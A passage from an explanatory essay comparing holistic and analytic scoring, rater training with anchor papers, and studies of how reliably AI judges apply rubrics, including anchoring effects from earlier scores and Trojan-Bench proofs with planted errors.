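This also fits Klein's result. Adding up scores from several questions cancels out some of the readers' disagreements, so a more consistent scoring method has less to improve.

A fair comparison should therefore account for marking time. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, explain that English examination boards usually have only one marker per essay because detailed mark schemes take so long to apply. They cite earlier research suggesting that several holistic markers can be more reliable than one analytic marker. They also developed a compromise called levels-only marking, in which markers pick a level for each objective but not an exact mark within it. Markers find choosing the exact mark slow and difficult, and an earlier study of various school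 examinations found that leaving it out loses little information.

Dividing the score into parts doesn't guarantee consistent grading, either. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), graders scored students' code for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation, and weren't told that one assignment appeared twice. Of the 22 who didn't notice the duplicate, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Matching all four grades is a demanding test, but the grade for correctness alone changed by an average of 1.79 points.

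### Do the two methods measure the same thing?

If Sadler is right, holistic and analytic scores should differ by more than chance. The data from Bouwer and colleagues allow a rough check. Two noisy measures of the same quality correlate imperfectly, and the standard correction divides their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A result near 1 means that the two methods rank the work the same way apart from noise. For one letter-writing task the result was

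0.83 / √(0.79 × 0.93) ≈ 0.97,

and for the other it was

0.63 / √(0.91 × 0.87) ≈ 0.71.

The paper's table gives 0.86 for the second task, but that does not follow from its other figures. The choice of method made almost no difference to the ranking on the first task but a considerable difference on the second. This supports a modest version of Sadler's claim, but doesn't show which method was more accurate on the second task.

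Medicine allows a better test, because examiners know in advance who should do well. In 1999 Hodges and colleagues had 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 practising physicians interview simulated patients. Examiners scored each interview with a checklist and with global ratings, the medical term for holistic ones. The physicians got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. The study was titled *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, and that view became common in medical education.

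The usual explanation is that experts take shortcuts. Suppose a checklist has 20 questions that a doctor might ask. A careful student asks 16 of them and still isn't sure what is wrong. An experienced physician asks six, recognizes the illness and moves on to treatment. The student scores 80% and the physician 30%, though the physician handled the case better. The checklist measures thoroughness, which is a reasonable sign of quality in a beginner but a poor one in an expert.

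Wood and Pugh pointed out that this view rests mainly on a study with only two psychiatry stations. They examined internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years, using nine stations on each of three occasions. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 of the 27 stations, while the ratings rose and the checklist scores did not at just one. They concluded that checklists can capture growing expertise and that examiners should choose a method to suit the purpose of the examination.

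Their study refutes the general claim that checklists can't detect expertise, but it doesn't show that they usually do. The remaining 13 stations fit neither pattern, and a station where neither score rises with training doesn't support checklists. The two studies also tested different people. Hodges and colleagues found the reversal among practising physicians, and Wood and Pugh tested none. Residents may still be at the stage where better doctors ask more of the right questions. Psychiatry may also be a special case, since interviewing well depends a good deal on how the doctor follows up what the patient says.

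A checklist may stop working as models improve. A rubric written for models that leave out important facts gives more points to answers that include many facts. A later model may give only the two facts the person needs, and its answer would score lower. A developer can test for this by having an expert answer some of the questions. If the expert scores below the models, someone should check whether the expert's answer is worse or just shorter.

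### One call or many for an AI judge

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, compares several ways of giving a rubric to an AI judge. It recommends the "single rubric" method, in which the judge receives the entire rubric and returns a score in one call to the model. The rubric can be holistic or itemised. For school essays it was a holistic scale from 1 to 6, and for biology questions it was a list of between 1 and 22 specific items. The study therefore mainly compares using one call with using several.

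They divided the work in two ways. For biology, the judge used a separate call to mark each item as met or not met, and a program added up the results. For the essays, and for a test of whether models had complied with harmful requests, another model turned the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria. A program then chose weights for these criteria using 85 artificial examples. The table gives the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale.

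| AI judge | Essays: one call | Essays: split | Harmful requests: one call | Harmful requests: split | Biology: one call | Biology: by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
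| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.148 |

On the essays, the holistic judge's scores were closer to the experts' for all five models, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1. But the experts had also scored the essays holistically, so the comparison favoured the holistic judge.

Splitting did the most harm on the test of harmful requests, where it roughly doubled or tripled the error. Whether a model complied is close to a single question, so partial criteria may give middling scores to answers that clearly complied or clearly didn't. Dev and colleagues also suspect that the criteria and weights, which came from a model and artificial data, fitted that data too closely. The results are therefore evidence against criteria generated this way, not against criteria that experts have written and checked. RubricBench found a similar weakness when judges wrote their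 own rubrics.

The biology results are the closest to a fair test of splitting because they used the experts' own items. Judging items separately reduced the error of the three smaller models and slightly increased that of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, but they would make sense if a small model overlooks items in a long list. On a fourth test, in which AI agents tried to order DNA, judging items separately raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.038 to 0.086.

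The report's main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the five judges with weaker models that also used the single-rubric method. It therefore measures the advantage of a better model, not the effect of scoring by parts or as a whole. The study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and might handle a long rubric in one call more easily.

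### Overall scores and trait scores from AI judges

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested how well five open models score essays from three collections. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.60 with human scores on a collection with one overall score per essay. Its best result was 0.41 on a collection scored on three separate traits and 0.32 on one scored on six.

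The collections also differ in their writers, tasks and scales. The essays with overall scores were by American school students, while the others were by people learning English, and nobody scored the same essays both ways. The figures therefore don't establish that AI judges are better at holistic scoring. They show little more than that good agreement on overall scores doesn't guarantee good agreement on traits.

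The effect of the instructions is more informative because the essays stayed the same. Kucia and colleagues gave the judges either the full rubric or only the trait names and the scale. For the overall score, the full rubric helped every model and raised Llama 70B's kappa from 0.53 to 0.60. For the six traits, it lowered Llama 70B's kappa from 0.32 to 0.24. The six-trait rubric is much longer, so length may be the cause, as it may have been for the small judges in the RAND study. A simple follow-up would be to give the judge one trait description at a time.

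Separate scores revealed an error that an overall score would have hidden. The judges were consistently harsher than people on grammar and conventions, and a very small set of human-scored essays was often enough to detect this. A developer who knows that a judge scores grammar 0.7 points too low can add 0.7 to each grammar score. This brings the scores closer to human ones on average, but it can't correct the rank of an essay that the judge placed too low among the others.

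Some arguments about human markers apply differently to AI judges. The main weakness of holistic scoring is that some markers are harsher than others, and a developer avoids this by using one judge with fixed instructions. The scores may still be wrong, but the same standard applies to all of them, which is often good enough for comparing models. The extra time that analytic scoring takes also matters less, since even a separate call for each criterion costs far less than a person's time.

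The argument for holistic scoring depends on the evaluator's expertise. Sadler had in mind an experienced academic who recognizes quality that no list of criteria describes. An AI judge that overlooks a false inequality in a polished proof gains nothing from scoring the proof as a whole. Holistic scoring can make such a judge less accurate, because style and confidence can influence the score more.

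### Choosing a method

Analytic scoring suits work where the criteria cover nearly everything that matters. Sadler himself set aside such technical tasks, for example a solution method that has to be correct, efficient and robust, because nothing else contributes to its quality. Analytic scoring is also better when only one person will mark each piece, or when someone will use the reasons for the score to improve the work or appeal the result. If failing one criterion should fail the whole answer, the developer should make that criterion a minimum requirement instead of relying on the sum of the scores.

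Holistic scoring suits work that can be good in many different ways, if the evaluators know the subject. It works best with several evaluators per piece, or when the aim is only to rank the work. A short written reason for each score makes the score easier to check.

Collecting both an overall score and scores for each part makes sense when the work might have serious flaws that the rubric's writer didn't foresee. *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System* (Bang) describes an American writing assessment that applies both holistic and analytic scoring to the same student work. The second score is most useful if it is independent of the first. Different people can give the two scores, or an AI judge can give them in separate calls. If one person has to give both, the order matters because the first score can influence the second.

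Averaging the two scores would lose most of the information in them. It is better to rank the work by each score and read the pieces whose ranks differ most. This suits two tests Sadler proposed for a set of criteria, which look for outstanding work that doesn't excel on all the criteria and for work that does well on all of them but isn't good. Finding either kind may mean that a criterion is missing or has the wrong weight. It may also mean that the holistic evaluator was impressed by the style or disliked the approach, so the evaluator should have to give a specific reason that someone else can check.

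Suppose the model's answer about summer gets three out of three on the marking scheme but a low holistic score, with the note "wrong about the Southern Hemisphere". A second person can confirm the mistake in a minute. The developer can then add a criterion for it and rescore every answer to the question, including those where holistic evaluators missed the same error.

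## Anchor papers and rater training

Whether evaluators score the parts or the whole, they need to agree on what work deserves a 4. A rubric alone rarely settles this, because people read words such as "clear" and "adequate" differently. As Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching raters to see*, a paper on training assessors in the health professions, "a rubric does not do the seeing for you". Testing organisations therefore train scorers and show them anchor papers before scoring starts.

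### A national scoring event

By 2012 the National Writing Project, an American organisation that trains teachers, had scored more than 40,000 pieces of student writing at nine national events. Scorers gave each piece an overall score from 1 to 6 and separate scores for six attributes, including structure and sentence fluency. Bang describes how the events worked.

Each year, the experts who designed the system first review its sample papers. Each of four age groups has anchor papers that illustrate the scores, training papers for practice, and calibration papers to check that scorers have learned the standard.

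Scorers also get commentaries on the samples. A commentary on the model's answer about summer might read, "3 out of 6. Explains the tilt and both of its effects clearly, but wrongly gives the whole world the same seasons." Without it, a scorer might assume the answer got a 3 for being short and then mark down other short answers.

At the event, scorers study the rubric and the anchor papers, practise, and discuss the commentaries. They must reach a set level of performance before official scoring begins. Experts who proved reliable at earlier events sit at each table to watch the scoring and help anyone whose scores become inaccurate.

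A scorer who qualifies in the morning may score differently by the afternoon, for instance more leniently after a run of weak papers. To catch this, the organisers have two people score a random 15% of the papers, and a senior scorer settles any difference of more than one point. They also mix in papers from earlier years. They chose 498 from the first three events, with 20 to 25 at each score for each age group, and had two people score them again every year from 2008 to 2011. The organisers calculate agreement as the scores come in, and scorers recalibrate after every meal and overnight break.

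Two scorers agreed on about 90% of the randomly chosen papers, but Bang counts scores one point apart as agreement, which is generous on a six-point scale. By this definition, two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would agree 44% of the time, and more often if both favoured the middle.

The papers from earlier years are a better check on drift. Scores from different years correlated at .73 to .83. Correlations don't show whether scorers became harsher or more lenient, so Bang also compared how many papers got each score in each year, and found little change. The organisers had picked these papers because earlier scorers agreed on them, so the standard may have been less stable on papers that were harder to score.

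### Solid and borderline anchors

An anchor paper can be typical of its level or only just reach it. Greatorex, Baird and Bell (2002), in *'Tools for the trade'*, compared the two kinds in an experiment with examiners for the GCSE, the examination that English pupils take at 16. The examiners marked English papers using a scheme that describes several levels, each covering a range of marks. One group saw sample scripts from the middle of each range, another saw scripts with the lowest mark in each range, and a third saw none. The samples came with the principal examiner's reasons for the marks.

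The three groups came equally close to the principal examiner's marks on average, but the group that saw mid-range scripts marked more strictly than the other two. A likely reason is that borderline work looks poor beside a typical example. Suppose a level covers 16 to 20 marks and the sample script has 18. A script that deserves 16 is clearly worse than the sample, so an examiner may put it in the level below. With a sample worth exactly 16, the examiner could see that the script is just good enough.

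Borderline anchor papers matter most near a pass mark, where a small change in severity alters decisions. They are also harder to obtain, because experts are most likely to disagree about them. Careful commentary is especially useful for these papers, and a pair, one just above the line and one just below it, would show the boundary better than either alone.

### What training changes

Training can change how severely scorers grade, how consistently they apply a standard, and what they think good work is. Severity is the easiest of these to correct afterwards. Suppose two people score four essays whose agreed scores are 5, 4, 3 and 2.

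| Essay | Agreed score | Harsh scorer | Harsh scorer plus 1 | Erratic scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both scorers miss the agreed score by one point on average. Adding one point to each of the harsh scorer's scores corrects them all. The erratic scorer's errors are −2, +1, +1 and 0, which average zero, so adding a constant wouldn't help, and the best essay stays in third place. To correct the erratic scores, the organisers would have to average in other people's scores or have someone score the essays again.

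Correcting for a scorer's severity works only if the scorer is equally harsh on everything, and someone first has to estimate that severity from papers with agreed scores. The correction also fails at the bottom of the scale. A harsh scorer gives a 1 both to essays worth 1 and to essays worth 2, and no later adjustment can separate them.

Training seems to improve raters' consistency more than it evens out their severity. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) studied 16 raters, half of them experienced, who scored essays for an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. They rated overlapping sets from a pool of 60 essays before and after training. Before training, the inexperienced raters were generally harsher and less consistent. Afterwards, most raters were more consistent and the two groups were more alike, but individual raters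 still differed significantly in severity. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the study compared the same raters before and after training.

Later work also suggests that differences in severity are hard to remove through training. Eckes cites several studies in which these differences remained after training, including one in which they persisted in groups of raters for three years. Measuring each scorer's severity and correcting for it is probably more practical. Bang's figures can't show whether the writing events avoided the problem, because the analysis treats the first and second readings as if they came from two raters. Many people did each reading, so the analysis can't separate one person's harshness from disagreement about particular papers.

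### Teaching a shared idea of quality

A scorer can be consistent and no harsher than anyone else, yet reward the wrong things. Frame-of-reference training tries to give all scorers the same idea of good work. Most research on it concerns people who rate employees. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical session of about 45 minutes. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality and describes behaviour at different levels. The trainees rate a practice video, write their ratings on a whiteboard and discuss them. The trainer then explains which rating the person in the video should get on each quality, and why.

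Two meta-analyses found that this kind of training makes raters more accurate. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared four kinds of training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated it with over four times as many studies. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports an average gain in accuracy of 0.83 standard deviations in the first and 0.50 in the second. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second. The two meta-analyses covered different studies and measured accuracy differently, which may explain the gap.

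Roch and colleagues found that the training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in how closely a rater's scores for different people on a given quality rise and fall with the experts' scores. This gain matters because adding a constant to a rater's scores can't correct this kind of error.

Teaching raters about common errors is less reliable. A trainer might warn them about the halo effect, in which one good quality raises the scores for all the others. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that such training reduces the errors it covers but can make ratings less accurate. A rater who has learned to avoid giving the same score on every criterion may give different scores even when the work is equally good on all of them.

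*Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman and Rentsch, 2009) gives direct evidence that frame-of-reference training changes what raters think good performance is. Trained raters' ideas of good performance were closer to a reference set than those of a control group, and raters whose ideas were closer also gave more accurate ratings.

In this research, "accurate" means close to the experts' scores, and the experts can be wrong. For the videos that Gorman and colleagues used, the correct scores were the consensus of three experienced graduate students. If the experts overlook a flaw in an anchor paper, raters trained on that paper learn to overlook it too, as they would from a marking scheme that left it out.

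### Why experienced examiners gained nothing from a meeting

*What makes marking reliable?* (Baird, Greatorex and Bell, 2004) reports the GCSE experiment with sample scripts and a second experiment. Neither sample scripts nor meetings made marking more reliable.

In the second experiment, history examiners marked some scripts and then split into three groups. In one group's meeting, the principal examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme. The second group decided this by discussion in its meeting, and the third group had no meeting. All the examiners then marked more scripts. Greatorex and colleagues report no significant difference in how well the examiners within each group agreed.

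The examiners valued meetings highly. In a survey after the experiment, 35 of the 45 examiners rated the usefulness of each part of their preparation from 1 to 7. The meeting and the mark scheme both averaged 6.25, sample scripts 5.40 and discussion with other examiners 5.17. Some said a meeting cleared up unusual answers or made them more confident. These may be real benefits, but examiners' confidence is a poor guide to how accurately they mark.

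The history examiners differed from the people in the meta-analyses, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. About two-thirds of the students in the studies that Gorman and colleagues pooled had never rated another person's performance, and the control group got only definitions and a general video. The history examiners had marked a similar paper that summer, and many probably shared a standard already. They also had a detailed mark scheme. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking*, a later study from Cambridge, likewise casts doubt on meetings only for experienced examiners. Training is most likely to help when raters don't yet know the standard or when the task or rubric is new, as it often is in grading AI output.

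Raters can train online rather than in person. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review of practice in British examinations, cites several studies in which online training was quicker and cheaper and did not harm accuracy. Setnik and colleagues suggest using automated exercises for basic skills, then recordings of real performances, and saving experts' time for discussing disagreements.

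### Graded examples for AI judges

Developers can put graded examples in an AI judge's prompt to serve as anchor papers. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a judge to score a financial assistant and noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer changed the scores of other, unrelated answers.

That led the researchers to test how much a judge's scores depend on how the prompt presents the scale. They had five AI judges score answers on a scale of 1 to 5, then changed the order of the five levels in the prompt or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. On a set of 2,780 answers, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Using letters changed 18% and 31% of their scores, respectively. Most changes were by one point.

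The judges' agreement with people barely changed, although Li and colleagues describe the changed scores as corrupted. With the levels in reverse order, Qwen3-8B's rank correlation with human scores went from 0.509 to 0.522, even though nearly half its scores changed. The new order may have affected how strictly the judge scored more than how well it could tell good answers from bad. A developer shouldn't compare scores from two versions of a prompt, but the changed scores aren't necessarily worse.

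For the same reason, their advice to try unconventional formats has weak support. The gains were small and differed between models. They also advise against ordering the levels randomly, but on this collection GPT-4o agreed most with people when the order was random.

Including a scored reference answer in the prompt had a larger effect. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4 points, several judges tended to give other answers a similar score. A reference with the full 5 points did not have this effect, and it produced some of the closest agreement with people. It also changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores, more than any change to the order or the labels did.

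An AI judge may still benefit from seeing imperfect examples. Li and colleagues gave the judge one reference at a time, whereas human scorers get a set that covers the scale. A judge that sees only an example worth 3 points may treat 3 as a normal score, and adding examples worth 1 and 5 might prevent that. Until someone tests this, a developer who wants to use graded examples should include both ends of the scale and compare the judge's scores with and without the examples.

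The developer should also keep some anchor papers out of the prompt. An AI judge's scores can shift when the provider updates the model or someone edits the instructions. If the judge rescores the held-out papers after each change, they would show whether it has become harsher, as the older papers did at the writing events.

### Earlier scores left in the prompt

Many systems have a model revise its answer until a judge accepts it, and the judge's prompt may still contain the previous version's score, which nobody meant as an anchor. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how such a score affects the new one. Eight judges scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also said that the answer was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers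 drew this score at random from the range below 4, so it contained no information about the answer.

| AI judge | Change in average score | Change in answers accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
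| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Every judge except Llama 3.1 8B gave measurably lower scores with history than without it, though for Llama 3.3 70B the change was tiny. The size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without history and 4.36 with it. The new score was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

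A judge that treats the earlier score as real has some reason to give it weight, as a person would, but the developer probably wants a second opinion. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the score, because the attempt number appeared only alongside it. The researchers didn't test earlier scores above the threshold, so it is unclear whether a high score would make a judge too generous.

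In another experiment, GPT-4.1 judged real messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had already labelled each message, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing any label, but only 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. On 219 other messages, showing it a wrong label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%.

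Telling the judge to ignore the history worked in one case and failed in another. When warned, GPT-4.1 was 74% accurate on the 219 messages whether or not it was shown the wrong label. But the score it gave the summary still dropped by 0.46, about as much as without the warning (0.43), and asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Removing old scores from the prompt is simpler and safer than adding a warning.

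### The right score without the reasons

Showing a judge an accurate score can help it, but only in a limited way. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) had three AI models review 98 pieces of health research that specialists had already reviewed and scored from 1 to 4. In one condition, the prompt included the specialists' rounded average score but presented it as another model's verdict. This raised the share of Llama 3.1 405B's scores that matched the specialists' from 64% to 84%. The smaller models also improved, by 6 to 20 points.

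The judges gave the supplied score only modest weight. When Preiss and Yang supplied each score from 1 to 4 in turn, the judges' final scores matched the supplied score 32% of the time. A judge that ignored it completely would have matched it 25% of the time.

The written reviews were less encouraging. Preiss and Yang used another model to list the points in the specialists' reviews and check whether the AI reviews covered them, counting each point as 1 if covered, 0.5 if partly covered and 0 if missing. For research that the AI had at first underrated, coverage of the specialists' favourable points averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. For research that it had overrated, coverage of their criticisms averaged only 0.20 to 0.24. Even when the supplied score had corrected the AI's score, coverage was only at the upper end of that range, so the reviews still missed most of the reasons for a lower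 score.

Part of this gap may arise because a general remark can easily match praise for originality, while a criticism often concerns one particular detail. No person checked the model's comparisons, and the AI reviewers were fairly old models. The result still matters to a developer who judges an AI reviewer by its scores alone, because the reviewer can give the right score without finding the flaws behind it.

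An anchor paper's commentary gives the reasons for its score, which the score alone doesn't show. A useful experiment would give one judge a few scored examples and another judge the same examples with experts' criticisms, then compare how many weaknesses each finds in new work.

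## Testing whether an AI judge applies the key

A judge can misapply even a correct and complete key. A developer can test for this by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of experts who applied the same key to the same work. The developer has to compare the verdicts on each criterion, because a point wrongly given and a point wrongly withheld cancel out in the total score.

### Counting two kinds of error

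Each item in such an audit is one answer paired with one criterion, which experts have labelled as met or unmet. A judge can wrongly credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or wrongly deny one that it does. Suppose the experts label 200 items and the judge then gives these verdicts:

| | Judge says met | Judge says unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Experts say met (160) | 152 | 8 |
| Experts say unmet (40) | 14 | 26 |

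The judge is right 89% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only (0.95 + 0.65)/2 = 0.80, because it marks 5% of the met criteria as unmet and 35% of the unmet ones as met.

The two error rates also show how far the judge distorts scores. Let c be the share of unmet criteria that it credits and d the share of met criteria that it denies. If all criteria have equal weight and errors are equally common in all answers, an answer that truly meets a share a of its criteria will on average score

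a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c = c + a(1 − c − d).

With the rates above, an answer that meets 90% of its criteria scores 89% and one that meets 40% scores 59%, so a real gap of 50 points shrinks to 30. That makes small differences between models harder to detect. If one model's style makes the judge more lenient, the models' ranking can also change.

The 35% is based on only 40 unmet criteria, so its margin of error is about 15 points. Adding answers from weaker models is an easy way to get more unmet criteria.

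The experts' labels need checking too, so two experts should label the items independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their disagreements afterwards. How often they agreed before settling them is a fair benchmark for the judge's results. If they often disagree about one criterion, its wording is probably at fault.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a large audit of this kind. Its 2,458 items come from AI agents that write research reports or work on software. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the records of the coding agents' work average 49,400. The researchers dropped about 6% of the original criteria because nobody could label them reproducibly, such as one that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date.

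Two groups of people labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.81) and went back to the evidence to settle the rest. Their rules about evidence were strict. For example, an agent's plan to run a test did not count as having run it. The labelling took about 500 hours.

Because the agents had met 83% of the coding criteria, Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, averaged over four kinds of criterion. Of the 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on research, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, at 89.4%. The two groups of people averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as a careful person, even though the comparison favours the people, because their verdict became the final label whenever the two groups agreed.

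A judge that does well on one kind of work may do worse on another. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, scored 89.8% on research and 74.0% on coding.

### Requirements overlooked and invented

Peng and colleagues found two main patterns in the strongest judges' errors. In the first, the judge accepts an answer that meets only part of the criterion. For example, one criterion required a table's row about a certain study to include the study's title, a statistical test and industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion, which were relevant, but none of the three required items.

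In the second, the judge adds a requirement. One research answer described a GitHub filter that catches code matching public code. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the answer for not explicitly calling the filter a necessary safeguard, which the criterion did not require.

A judge can also replace the criterion with a rule of its own. One criterion required an agent to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the judge, passed an agent that wrote in English, because the user had written in English.

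The same judge can be strict on one kind of work and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements on coding tasks but accepted near-matches on research tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 did roughly the reverse.

A developer who knows which error a judge makes more often can try to correct it by changing the judge's instructions, but should measure the result. On coding tasks, telling the judge to demand explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's, a stronger model, by 9.2 points.

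### Which criteria judges misapply

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,486 items from tests of instruction-following into 13 kinds of criterion and identified five on which most judges underperform. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Kind of criterion | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on the topic | 72.9 | 83.5 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
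| Following a format | 75.9 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 84.9 |
| Meeting a standard of quality | 74.8 | 83.2 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Completing the task | 73.5 | 86.6 | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| Keeping to a role | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| All 13 kinds | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

Three of the four judges did worse on each of the five criteria than their own average. Most of these criteria are matters of degree, such as whether a reply sounds like a painfully shy child. But these drops are modest, and often smaller than the differences between judges. On criteria about the order of items, gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o only 61.3%. So a general list of hard criteria is a poor substitute for testing the judge that will do the grading.

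The figures also depend on how Pan and colleagues built the set. Four AI judges first graded complete checklists, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the four disagreed, so the set excludes any mistake that all four made at this stage. The same four then judged each remaining criterion separately. Their verdict became the label if they agreed, and o3 and another model decided if they didn't. People agreed with 85% of a sample of 160 labels, so even a perfect judge might not score much above 85%. On the harder part of the set, o3 came first with a balanced accuracy of 84.8%, but it had helped decide the labels.

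The way the labels were made also weakens the evidence for the paper's advice to judge one criterion per call. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82% when it judged one criterion at a time and 70% when it judged the whole checklist. But GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges, so many of the labels were its own earlier verdicts on single criteria. On the harder part, where other models had set the labels, judging one criterion at a time improved accuracy by only about four points.

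Peng and colleagues give better evidence that long work needs a separate call for each criterion. On research reports, putting several criteria in one call made little consistent difference. On the much longer coding records, GLM-5.1's accuracy fell 23 points with four criteria per call and 35 with five, and the other judges also became less accurate. The exact losses are uncertain because this test used a fifth of the items and probably included only about 30 unmet coding criteria. The RAND study's case for a single call may still hold for short answers.

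### Proofs with planted errors

Marking schemes with partial credit are harder to apply than yes-or-no criteria. To test whether AI judges can apply them, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues made Trojan-Bench (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026), a set of 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They started from correct solutions, chose a target score for each, and inserted errors that the marking scheme penalizes. About a third of the errors were logical gaps, and others included misapplied theorems and calculation mistakes. The set therefore mostly tests whether a judge catches flaws that the key covers.

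Two experts scored each solution from 0 to 7 and then agreed on a final score. Their independent scores had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76 and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. No AI judge reached a kappa of 0.70 against the final scores, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best result was 0.53. The table shows some of the judges, using the most common score from 16 runs. The last two columns show how many points too high (+) or too low (−) the judge scored on average.

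| AI judge | Kappa, no key | Kappa, full key | Points off, no key | Points off, full key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.49 | 0.65 | −1.08 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.64 | −0.06 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | −0.56 | +0.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.25 | +1.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.33 | 0.45 | +1.58 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.31 | +1.81 |
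| Kimi K2.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.06 | +1.27 | +3.04 |

Four of these judges did worse with the key. For GPT-5 mini the difference is too small to mean much, but for the other three it is large. The key also made most judges more generous. Over 14 judges, the average score was 0.5 points too low without the key and 1.5 points too high with it. (An appendix to the paper describes the direction the other way round, but its tables and examples show that the judges over-scored.)

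In the most extreme case, the experts gave 0 points to a solution to a problem about sharing cupcakes. The solution set up the wrong graph at the start, so nothing after that worked. Without the key, Kimi K2.5 listed six major faults and gave an average of 0.69 points. With the key, it called the same graph "a viable reformulation" and gave 7 points in all 16 runs. GPT-5 mini, also given the key, identified the graph as wrong but still gave partial credit for the later steps that depended on it.

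Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to how a marking scheme divides the task. A weak judge grades each line separately and awards points when the right theorem appears in the right place, without checking whether an earlier mistake invalidates that step. A scheme can guard against this by stating which lines depend on which, or by capping the total when an early step fails.

The effect may be smaller on ordinary work, because these solutions began as copies of the correct one and so resemble the key more closely than most failed proofs do. On ProofBench, where models wrote the proofs, all six judges that Ma and colleagues compared came closer to the experts' scores when given a key.

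### Asking the same judge again

When a judge is unreliable, an easy remedy is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. If each run is right with probability p, the majority of three runs is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

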